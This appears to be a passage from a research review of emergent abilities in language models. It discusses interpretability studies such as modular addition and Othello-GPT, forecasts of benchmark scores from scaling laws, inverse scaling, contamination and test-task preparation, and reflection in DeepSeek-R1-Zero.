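for a few values of k. Each term is 1 if c is correct. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. Other values of k give that answer a much lower score, so together they single out the right one.

Performance collapsed when the researchers removed these values of k from the calculation, but stayed the same or improved when they removed everything else. They could therefore measure how well the trigonometric method worked on its own at each point in training. The network had memorised the training pairs by about pass 1,400 through the data. It then steadily built up the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400, while its performance on new pairs remained poor. That performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, which pushes parameters towards smaller values during training, removed the memorised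 answers.

The network's abrupt gain was thus the last stage of gradual progress, and a researcher who knew what to measure would have had warning of it thousands of training passes earlier. But Nanda and colleagues found the right measure only after they had analysed the internal workings of the trained network. The explanation also may not apply to language models. Lubana and colleagues point out that it depends on a stage of memorising a fixed training set, whereas researchers usually study emergence in models that rarely see the same example twice.

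### The board inside Othello-GPT

The board game Othello provides a test of the idea that a network that learns to predict data well also learns a model of whatever produced the data. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in lists such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

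The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers altered the activity so that the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a much simpler probe works if it is trained to label discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

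The board representation was unplanned, and it affects what the network does. But Othello is a favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the state of the board. Ordinary text leaves out much of what a reader would need to reconstruct the situation it describes.

### Mechanisms in a commercial language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced similar mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model built for public use. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, then tested their conclusions on the model itself. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. It was therefore combining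 two facts, as the theories of skill composition suppose, instead of recalling a stored answer about Dallas.

They also looked at addition, the task behind some of the best-known sudden gains. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum in one set of pathways and computes the last digit, 5, in another. It then combines the two results to get 95. Neither result is enough on its own, so improvement in one might have little effect on accuracy until the other is good enough. But the researchers studied the finished model and did not track when each pathway formed. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

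### Whether accuracy curves can show emergence

Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence is a simpler internal description that still predicts behaviour. They list five typical signs, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that appears with size, a rapid change of phase, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the use of what was learned on one task to solve others. A larger model could become more accurate without any such reorganisation, by adding many unrelated tricks.

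The network for modular addition meets this standard. A few angles and a trigonometric formula replace a table of 12,769 answers, and the network loses the ability when they are removed. The network also supports the claim that accuracy curves can't settle the matter, because its accuracy on new pairs stayed low while the simpler organisation was forming. Othello-GPT partly meets the standard, because changes to a description of the board, with three possible states for each of 64 squares, predict how its moves will change.

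For full-size language models, the evidence is mixed. The swap from Texas to California works because that piece of behaviour has a simple description as two facts in sequence. But Krakauer and colleagues also quote Anthropic's researchers on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts". A language model may therefore have compact mechanisms for some tasks but not for many others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that methods for explaining networks have fallen behind what the networks can do.

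Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes nearly the opposite view. Havlík argues that network abilities are emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons, and that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss this. Havlík compares networks to the weather and cites a finding that changing one starting parameter by about 10^−10 can alter the result as much as choosing all of them afresh. Such sensitivity makes single runs hard to predict in detail, but it doesn't prevent higher-level regularities, such as the similar order in which different model families learn simple tasks. Researchers can also sometimes derive an ability from a network's parts, as they did for the modular addition network.

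The strongest support for Krakauer and colleagues comes from networks that predict well with a poor internal model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the forces on the planets. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law of gravity, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted these force predictions and found only meaningless ones, which differed between sets of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

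They found a related weakness in networks trained on Othello. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the correct one. This does not contradict the earlier interventions on Othello-GPT, since a network can use a representation of the board and still get details wrong when they do not affect the next move. Training on next-move prediction rewards only the distinctions that help predict the next move, so a developer can't assume that the network has learned the others.

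Vafa and colleagues found these failures without examining the networks' internals. They gave each network a new task that depended on the same underlying rules, and its answers revealed problems that accuracy on the original task could not have revealed. A developer who wants to know whether an ability will carry over can therefore learn a good deal by changing the task, even when a model is too large and complicated to explain from the inside.

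## Predictions checked against larger models

Researchers can try to forecast a capability without knowing the mechanism behind it. They fit a curve to the scores of small models, extend it to predict a larger model's score, and compare the prediction with the actual score. The strength of a successful forecast as evidence depends largely on whether they made it before seeing that score.

Fitting a curve involves many decisions, such as which models to include, which metric to use and what shape the curve should have. Researchers who already know the large model's score can revise these decisions until the curve passes close to it, often without meaning to. Suppose there are ten reasonable procedures, and each has a 20% chance of landing within five points of the true score by luck. If the errors are independent, someone who tries all ten and publishes the best has an 89% chance of landing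 that close, compared with 20% for someone who commits to one procedure in advance.

Most studies test their forecasts on models that already exist. Researchers fit a curve to the smaller models in a family and compare its predictions with the largest models' actual scores. Those scores are kept out of the fit, but the researchers may still have chosen their method after seeing how well it predicted them. A forecast registered before the large model has finished training avoids this problem, but such forecasts are rare.

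### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Forecasters usually work in two steps. They use a scaling law to turn the planned training compute into a predicted loss, and then a second curve to turn that loss into a task score. A common choice for the second curve is the logistic function

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a is how far the score can rise above b. L₀ is the loss at which the score has risen halfway, and k determines how steep the rise is.

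Forecasts of a larger model's loss can be very accurate. Marin, a team that releases its language models openly, trained a series called Delphi with compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the training run and came within 0.2% of the true loss.

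A small error in the predicted loss can noticeably change the predicted score where the second curve is steep. Suppose guessing scores 25%, the score can rise by another 60 points, L₀ is 2.2 and k is 20. If the true loss is 2.2, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about six points. An error of 0.2% (about 0.004), as in the Delphi forecast, changes it by just over one point. If the true loss is 2.6, the model still scores at chance, and either error has almost no effect on the predicted score.

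The second step can produce much larger errors, because the small models may not show where the curve starts to rise. Suppose they all have losses of 2.6 or more. They score 25.0% whether L₀ is 2.2 or 2.0, so researchers can't use their results to tell which curve is right. But a large model with a loss of 2.1 would score 78% if L₀ is 2.2 and 32% if it is 2.0. Du and colleagues found loss thresholds that create this situation.

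Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error of the second step alone by giving logistic curves the true loss of each later checkpoint. Over 66 tasks, the predicted scores were still wrong by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large for models with a different design and different training data as for reruns with a new random seed.

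Marin's team had the same problem, because Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on the benchmarks it wanted to predict. The team therefore tracked the probability that the models gave to the right answer, which improves smoothly. To estimate how that probability translates into a score, it used models from other developers, some of which score above chance. This estimate assumes that the relation is the same for models trained on different data.

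### The GPT-4 coding forecast

The best-known advance forecast of a capability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. OpenAI fitted a power law directly to the pass rate, the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The fit used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the other forecasts as almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

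OpenAI's forecast is strong evidence that developers can sometimes predict a useful skill across a large gap in compute. OpenAI had named the benchmark, the metric and the value beforehand, and a thousandfold extrapolation could easily have been wrong. But OpenAI could include a problem only if the smaller models solved it at least occasionally, because it needed a nonzero pass rate to fit. The forecast therefore predicted how much an existing skill would improve and excluded the problems on which a new skill might have appeared.

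Rogers and Luccioni reply that the developers had chosen the target beforehand. This makes the forecast a better test, but it also means that programming was not an unplanned capability of GPT-4. The result supports expecting a named skill to keep improving, but it is much weaker support for expecting skills that nobody has thought to measure.

One success also can't show how often such forecasts succeed, because a company has little reason to publish its failures. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

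### Trends that reversed

A trend can also change direction. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the 11 winning tasks.

The hindsight neglect task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose Anna had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, took the bet and won. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $85 on average. But in all the prompt's worked examples, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost. A model could therefore answer every example correctly from the result alone, and larger models were more likely to pick up this wrong rule.

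In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues then tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered at the largest size, and on one it improved throughout. GPT-4 also reversed the decline on the hindsight neglect task.

Anyone who extended the contest's curves would have predicted that the largest models would do even worse on these tasks, and would usually have been wrong. The reversals suggest that some failures that look like limits of the method will go away with scale. They don't show how often an upward trend turns downward, because the organisers selected tasks on which performance was falling.

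### The probability of the wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though each question has one right answer and the model's probability for it can be read off directly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that the score depends on which option has the highest probability, so a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

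The table gives invented probabilities from four models of increasing size for the question "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", with the options carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen. The rest of each model's probability goes to words outside these options.

| Model | Carbon dioxide (right) | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Right option's share of the three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 43% | 1 |
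| Second | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 40% | 0 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 46% | 1 |
| Largest | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 46% | 0 |

The probability of the right answer rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.40, but the score goes from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0. The two largest models give the right option the same share of the total, but only one of them answers correctly. The score is certain only once that share passes 50%. A forecaster who predicted all four values in the second column exactly would still not know any of the scores.

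Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they scored models by the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That fell to about 40% when they used the right option's share of the total probability given to the available options. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy.

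Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If larger models tend to learn a common misconception before they learn the correct answer, many questions will shift in the same direction at once. Knowing the average probability of the wrong options doesn't help much either, because a model gets a question wrong if any single wrong option is more probable than the right one.

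A metric can make a curve look smoother without making a larger model's score easier to predict. In the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, the Brier score removed some of LaMDA's jumps. But that score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, and the 2024 paper found it not much easier to predict than accuracy. The researchers suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. They don't know whether that would work, because the probability of a wrong option can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

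### How often a regular law appears

If forecasts fail on some tasks, it matters how common those tasks are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested many small language models on 46 tasks. They found that the score follows a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss on 18 of the tasks, or 39%.

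They sorted the other 28 tasks by how the pattern failed. On some, performance fell with scale or changed direction. On others it was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. A task with a sudden rise counts as irregular even if the largest models do it well, because a line through the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The 39% is therefore not the share of tasks on which larger models improve.

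The trend for a single task can also depend on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in a later project, which offered more answer choices. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also matters. On one test, models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, seemed to improve faster or slower than models trained on another collection, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

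Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skip the loss and fit benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, with a law that has only two parameters:

−ln(accuracy) = AC^(−b)

OpenAI used this form for GPT-4's pass rate. For example, if accuracy goes from 20% to 40% with ten times the compute, the law predicts 59% after another tenfold increase and 74% after a third. Krajewski and colleagues found that the law accurately described the results for models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens.

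The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, so their models differed only in scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the law only to models that already scored above chance, which leaves out the range where scores stay flat and forecasts are hardest. Lourie and colleagues used results from models trained on different collections of text and for different lengths of time, and did not filter the tasks. They conclude that regular laws often exist, but that researchers have to check for one in their own setting before relying on it.

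A developer who controls the whole training process is closer to Krajewski's conditions and can expect better forecasts than an outsider who compares published models. But the law applies to a fixed training recipe, and developers usually change the data and the design from one large model to the next.

Forecasts of an average over many tasks are more reliable than forecasts of a single task. Gadre and colleagues reported clear trends in the average even though individual tasks were hard to predict. This is partly because errors on different tasks can offset each other. If forecasts for 16 tasks are each wrong by about eight points, and the errors are independent, their average will be wrong by only about two points.

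### Finding a signal in models that score zero

The most important forecasts concern tasks that no current model can do. Researchers cannot extrapolate a trend from scores of zero, so several groups have looked for ways to measure progress before scores begin to rise.

The most direct way to make such predictions is to sample many more answers from the model, since a small test can miss rare successes. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* introduced a method called PassUntil, which samples answers until one is right and uses the number of attempts to estimate the pass rate. The researchers used it to predict the code-generation performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training began, with an error of 0.05%. On some other tasks, the pass rate rose faster than an ordinary scaling law would predict.

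PassUntil takes more computation as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of one in a million, each success takes a million attempts on average, and the model may have to write a whole program in each attempt. The method also requires answers that are hard to guess. On a test with four options, a model that picks at random needs only four attempts on average to get a question right.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues instead gave small models different amounts of extra training on examples of a task. Performance then began to rise at a smaller scale, and more examples lowered that scale further. They measured how the scale changed as they reduced the number of examples, and used the trend to estimate where performance would begin to rise for models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models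 with up to four times the compute would have the ability. That is useful warning for the next training run, but the range is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in the GPT-4 forecast.

Van Adrichem and colleagues give the model part of the answer. For example, the problem might be to work out how much a shop takes in a week if it sells 12 pens a day at $3 each. A hint might be the first half of a worked solution, which gives the daily takings as $36. It might also be the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. The researchers measure the score at several levels of help, fit one curve to all the results, and use it to predict how a larger model will score with no help.

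Their model for the relation is roughly

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the level of help, and the βs are constants to estimate. On this curve, a certain amount of help always makes up for a certain factor of compute. The full version adds a minimum and a maximum score.

Without hints, Delphi models scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP. When the prompt included a hint, a solution with half of its words hidden, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Using only models with up to 10^20 FLOP and help from a stronger model, the researchers predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within three points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families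 and harder tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

These are large improvements, but the researchers measured them on finished models. Their main comparison also leaves out every combination of model family and test on which all the models scored zero without help, because they consider prediction trivial there. It isn't trivial for a developer, because nobody knows before the run whether the large model will still score zero. A useful method has to avoid false alarms as well as missed capabilities.

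Averaging over several random seeds also made the forecasts much more accurate, as the earlier experiments with repeated runs would suggest. The Delphi forecasts that used a stronger model's help had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several seeds at most model sizes, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

Like the hints, the method Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* requires a worked solution to every problem. They feed an expert's solution through the model and record how well it predicts each next token, giving more weight to important tokens, such as rare words or points where the model is uncertain. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the solution up to that point.

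They used these measures to rank 18 models on tests of mathematics, science and programming that they hadn't used to choose the measures. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. The ranking helps a developer choose between models but doesn't predict how well any of them will do. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues extended the curves from early checkpoints across an 18-fold increase in compute, and their error was roughly half that of existing methods.

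Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the scores of other networks instead of choosing a formula for the curve. It learned from 144 training runs. Given the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the new model assigned to individual tokens, it predicted the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic predictions used the true future loss.

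One comparison casts doubt on the usual two-step method. On eight of ten standard tests, a version of the forecasting network that received only the earlier scores did better than one that also received the average loss. The average loss apparently added little to what the scores already showed. The probabilities of individual tokens did help, probably because two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different things. The network also gave a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and they did so 77.6% of the time. A developer can use such a range to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one.

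### Forecasting the best result for a given budget

Developers planning a model also want to know what score it could reach after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this with a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of post-trained models at a given level of pretraining compute do not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

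The researchers fitted the boundaries to models from one period and checked them on models released in the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points is large here, because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary and such an error could mean that 4% did. Over all six tests, the boundary that used compute had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for one that ignored it.

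On the mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly exceeded the boundary for the same compute. The researchers compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the result measures how quickly methods improve, not how larger models perform. It shows that a forecast based on compute alone can become too low within a few months, at least in mathematics.

### Predicting when a mechanism will form

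All these methods forecast scores, but Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tried to forecast when induction heads would form during training. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text, and it relies on another head that looks at the previous token. The previous-token head forms first, so Dong used it as an early sign that an induction head would form.

In five Pythia models, the induction head was half developed at about 1.241 times the training step at which the earlier head was half developed. If the earlier head reached that point at step 1,000, the induction head would reach it at about step 1,241. Dong fixed this ratio and applied it to six other models. All six forecasts fell within the 25% margin Dong had registered beforehand, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, which is from another family and had different training data, the ratio was 1.244.

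In a second version, Dong used only the strength of the earlier head at step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, when none of the models had the ability yet. All six forecasts were again within the margin, with a median error of 12.8%. Forecasts from randomly chosen heads were no better than guessing, so it is unlikely that just any internal measurement would have worked.

The evidence is good for this one mechanism, but the test was not very hard. Five of the six new models were Pythia models trained on a version of the same text with duplicates removed, and all six already existed. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The work covers models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Dong acknowledges it does not yet predict results on any set of benchmarks.

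Dong's result can be reconciled with that of Baherwani and colleagues, though Dong presents it as a counterexample to claims, including theirs, that the timing is random. Baherwani and colleagues compared runs with different seeds and found that the same ability appeared at different times, while Dong looked at an earlier event within the same run. If a seed delays both heads, the ratio between the times they appear can stay the same even though neither time can be predicted before training begins. A developer can therefore use Dong's method to predict that an ability will appear in the current run, but not which of two planned runs will get it first.

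Some of Dong's other experiments support the view that timing is partly random. In small artificial tasks that were hard to learn, the time before success was close to memoryless, meaning that the time already spent on a run was of little use in predicting how much longer it would take. In a memoryless process, one run in ten succeeds within about a tenth of the average time, and one in ten takes more than 2.3 times the average. Even a perfect estimate of the average would be a poor forecast for a single run.

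Another experiment shows that a forecast based on loss can miss a decline in a model's ability to learn a skill. Dong trained a small Pythia model on plain text before adding passages of repeated tokens, from which it could learn to form an induction head. After 1,200 steps of plain text, the model still learned to form one. After 3,600 steps, it failed to do so within another 4,400 steps, even though the share of repeated passages was the same. The validation loss had fallen smoothly throughout the training on plain text, so a developer could not have seen from the loss curve that the model was becoming unable to learn the skill.

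## Experiments that separate scale from data, prompts and later training

An accurate forecast doesn't show what produced the score. A large model may solve school mathematics problems as predicted because of its size, because its training text contained many similar problems, because the prompt showed it how to answer, or because post-training taught it the skill directly. If size is the cause, the next larger model should do better even at tasks nobody prepared it for, whereas if preparation is the cause, developers should expect to prepare a model for each new skill.

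Each rival explanation suggests an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Possible cause of the capability | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Similar examples in the training data | Train two models of the same size, one of them without those examples |
| Contamination | Remove the test questions and close variants and train again, or write new questions of equal difficulty |
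| A helpful prompt | Ask one model the same questions with and without worked examples, instructions or a set format |
| Instruction tuning (post-training on instructions and good responses to them) | Test the model before and after, or give every model the same tuning |
| Reward-based training | Compare the trained model with its base model and allow both many attempts |

Researchers can study the effects of prompts and post-training using models that are already pretrained. To study pretraining data, they usually have to pretrain new models, so most of those experiments use small ones.

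### Abilities without worked examples or instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models without instruction tuning on 22 tasks, using prompts that contained no worked examples. Few of the abilities that other researchers had called emergent remained. According to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), Lu and colleagues argue that in-context learning can explain most emergent capabilities. If so, Wei's long list of abilities would reduce to something like one general ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

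The result is hard to apply to current models because developers now put them through long post-training, which this design deliberately leaves out. The design may also underestimate what a base model can do, because the model may not respond to a bare question with an answer.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the questions from five mathematics tests and changed only the text around each question. The model averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% when they wrapped the question in a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases, so a score of zero under one prompt is poor evidence that an ability is missing.

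It's also unclear how much of a model's performance worked examples can explain. Two worked additions in a prompt show the model that it should add, but they contain too little information to teach it how to carry digits. If the model then adds correctly, it must have learned most of the skill during training.

The main reply to Lu and colleagues is that in-context learning is itself an unplanned capability. Even if it explains every other capability on the list, researchers still have to explain how a network trained only to predict the next token came to learn from its prompt.

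### Data that produce in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They trained small transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. In the basic version, a character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels in its parameters.

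Some sequences, called "bursty", also offered an easier way to label the ninth character. It had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could find its label in the sequence itself. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not simply choose the most common label.

To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed the network four examples of each of two characters it had never seen, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. They then asked it to label another example. Memorised labels could not help, and guessing would score 50%.

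Networks did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty, and when there were more characters to learn, each appearing less often. Both conditions were necessary. Performance also improved when a character's label changed from one sequence to another, and when different people's handwriting made examples of the same character look less alike. These changes made memorising harder, and the networks relied more on the current sequence.

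Ordinary text has the same properties. A librarian's surname may appear five times on one web page and almost nowhere else, and a word such as "bank" has different meanings on different pages. Most words are rare, and word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is about a tenth as common as the first. In most of the experiments, networks that learned from context were poor at memorising labels. But when the character frequencies followed Zipf's law, one network could memorise the labels of common characters and use context to label new ones.

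Network design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not acquire in-context learning when trained on the same data, even with the same number of parameters.

Experiments by Chan and colleagues show that in-context learning, though unplanned in language models, depends on specific features of the training data, and that a small network can acquire a simple form of it. A developer who knew this could produce it on purpose. However, the experiments tested only a choice between two labels. Learning a new format for legal summaries from three examples may require much more than training on bursty data, in which items appear in clusters.

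### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied how much developers prepare their models for the kind of question in a benchmark, which they call "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, this doesn't require training on the test questions themselves. A developer might include other multiple-choice exams in the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives small models the best benchmark scores.

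They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to mention such preparation in technical reports, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

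The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically insignificant. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some went from chance to well above it.

As a check, the researchers gave extra training only to a set of older models, which recreated the gap between old and new. When they gave more of the same training to both groups, the gap disappeared again.

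The extra training also changed how ability appeared to emerge on MMLU. The older models had begun to beat chance at about 10^22 FLOP, but after training on 64,000 examples they did so at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A straight line in the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in their scores before this training and 95% after it. Switching the metric to the Brier score did not have the same effect, and MMLU scores still rose sharply. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* also found that training on a task lets improvement start in smaller models.

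Much of the early flat stretch in MMLU scores therefore reflects small models' difficulty with the multiple-choice format. Once every model has had the same preparation, training compute explains nearly all the remaining differences in scores. This is evidence that scale improves MMLU performance steadily rather than suddenly.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because a model may learn a good deal of mathematics, as well as the answer format, from hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples. Scores after such training show how well a base model can learn the skill, which is useful to a developer who has the data, but they give little evidence of whether the skill would appear without that training.

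*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends the same procedure as a default for benchmarks. It requires suitable training data for each test, and for many tasks that data is expensive or doesn't exist.

### Contamination

The same researchers found a way to tell preparation from contamination. Newer models had no significant advantage on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, when they were scored on which answer they rated the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed under letters, the newer models did better. If they had memorised the questions, they should have done better in the original format too. Likewise, the newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

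Contamination does happen. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite earlier work that found benchmark-specific data in Alpaca and Vicuna, two public collections of instruction-tuning examples, and findings that models often do better on tests published before the models were trained. However, early publication can raise scores either through contamination or by letting developers prepare models for a test's format.

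Developers who can read their own training data can search it for overlap with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. The last search requires judgement about how similar is too similar.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

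Reinforcement learning offers a different test of how much human guidance a capability needs. A model makes attempts, receives rewards for good ones, and becomes more likely to behave as it did in those. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

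For each question, the base model wrote a group of solutions. A program rewarded those with the right final answer, and a smaller set of rules rewarded the requested layout, with reasoning first and the answer after it. Nobody marked the reasoning. The training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

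Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and right solutions get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematics students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait" when reconsidering a step as an "aha moment", a phrase the model also used about itself in one solution.

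This took much less human labour than writing out solutions, but people still had to supply hard questions with answers that a program could check. The improvement in mathematics was planned, because training rewarded correct mathematics. Reflection was more plausibly unplanned, because no reward depended on it directly. The reward may have created reflection or only made it more common, depending on what the base model could already do.

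### Reflection before the reward

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions. Even before any reinforcement learning, its answers included phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but solutions with them were not necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also question whether longer solutions are a sign of better reasoning. GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length, so a long wrong solution receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Training can therefore lengthen wrong solutions even if the extra text does nothing useful. When they removed this bias, solutions stopped growing steadily longer and accuracy stayed about the same.

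Other researchers found traces of reflection in ordinary pretrained models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that one model reflected without prompting in about 0.6% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data, and found that the models became better at pointing out and correcting errors as pretraining continued.

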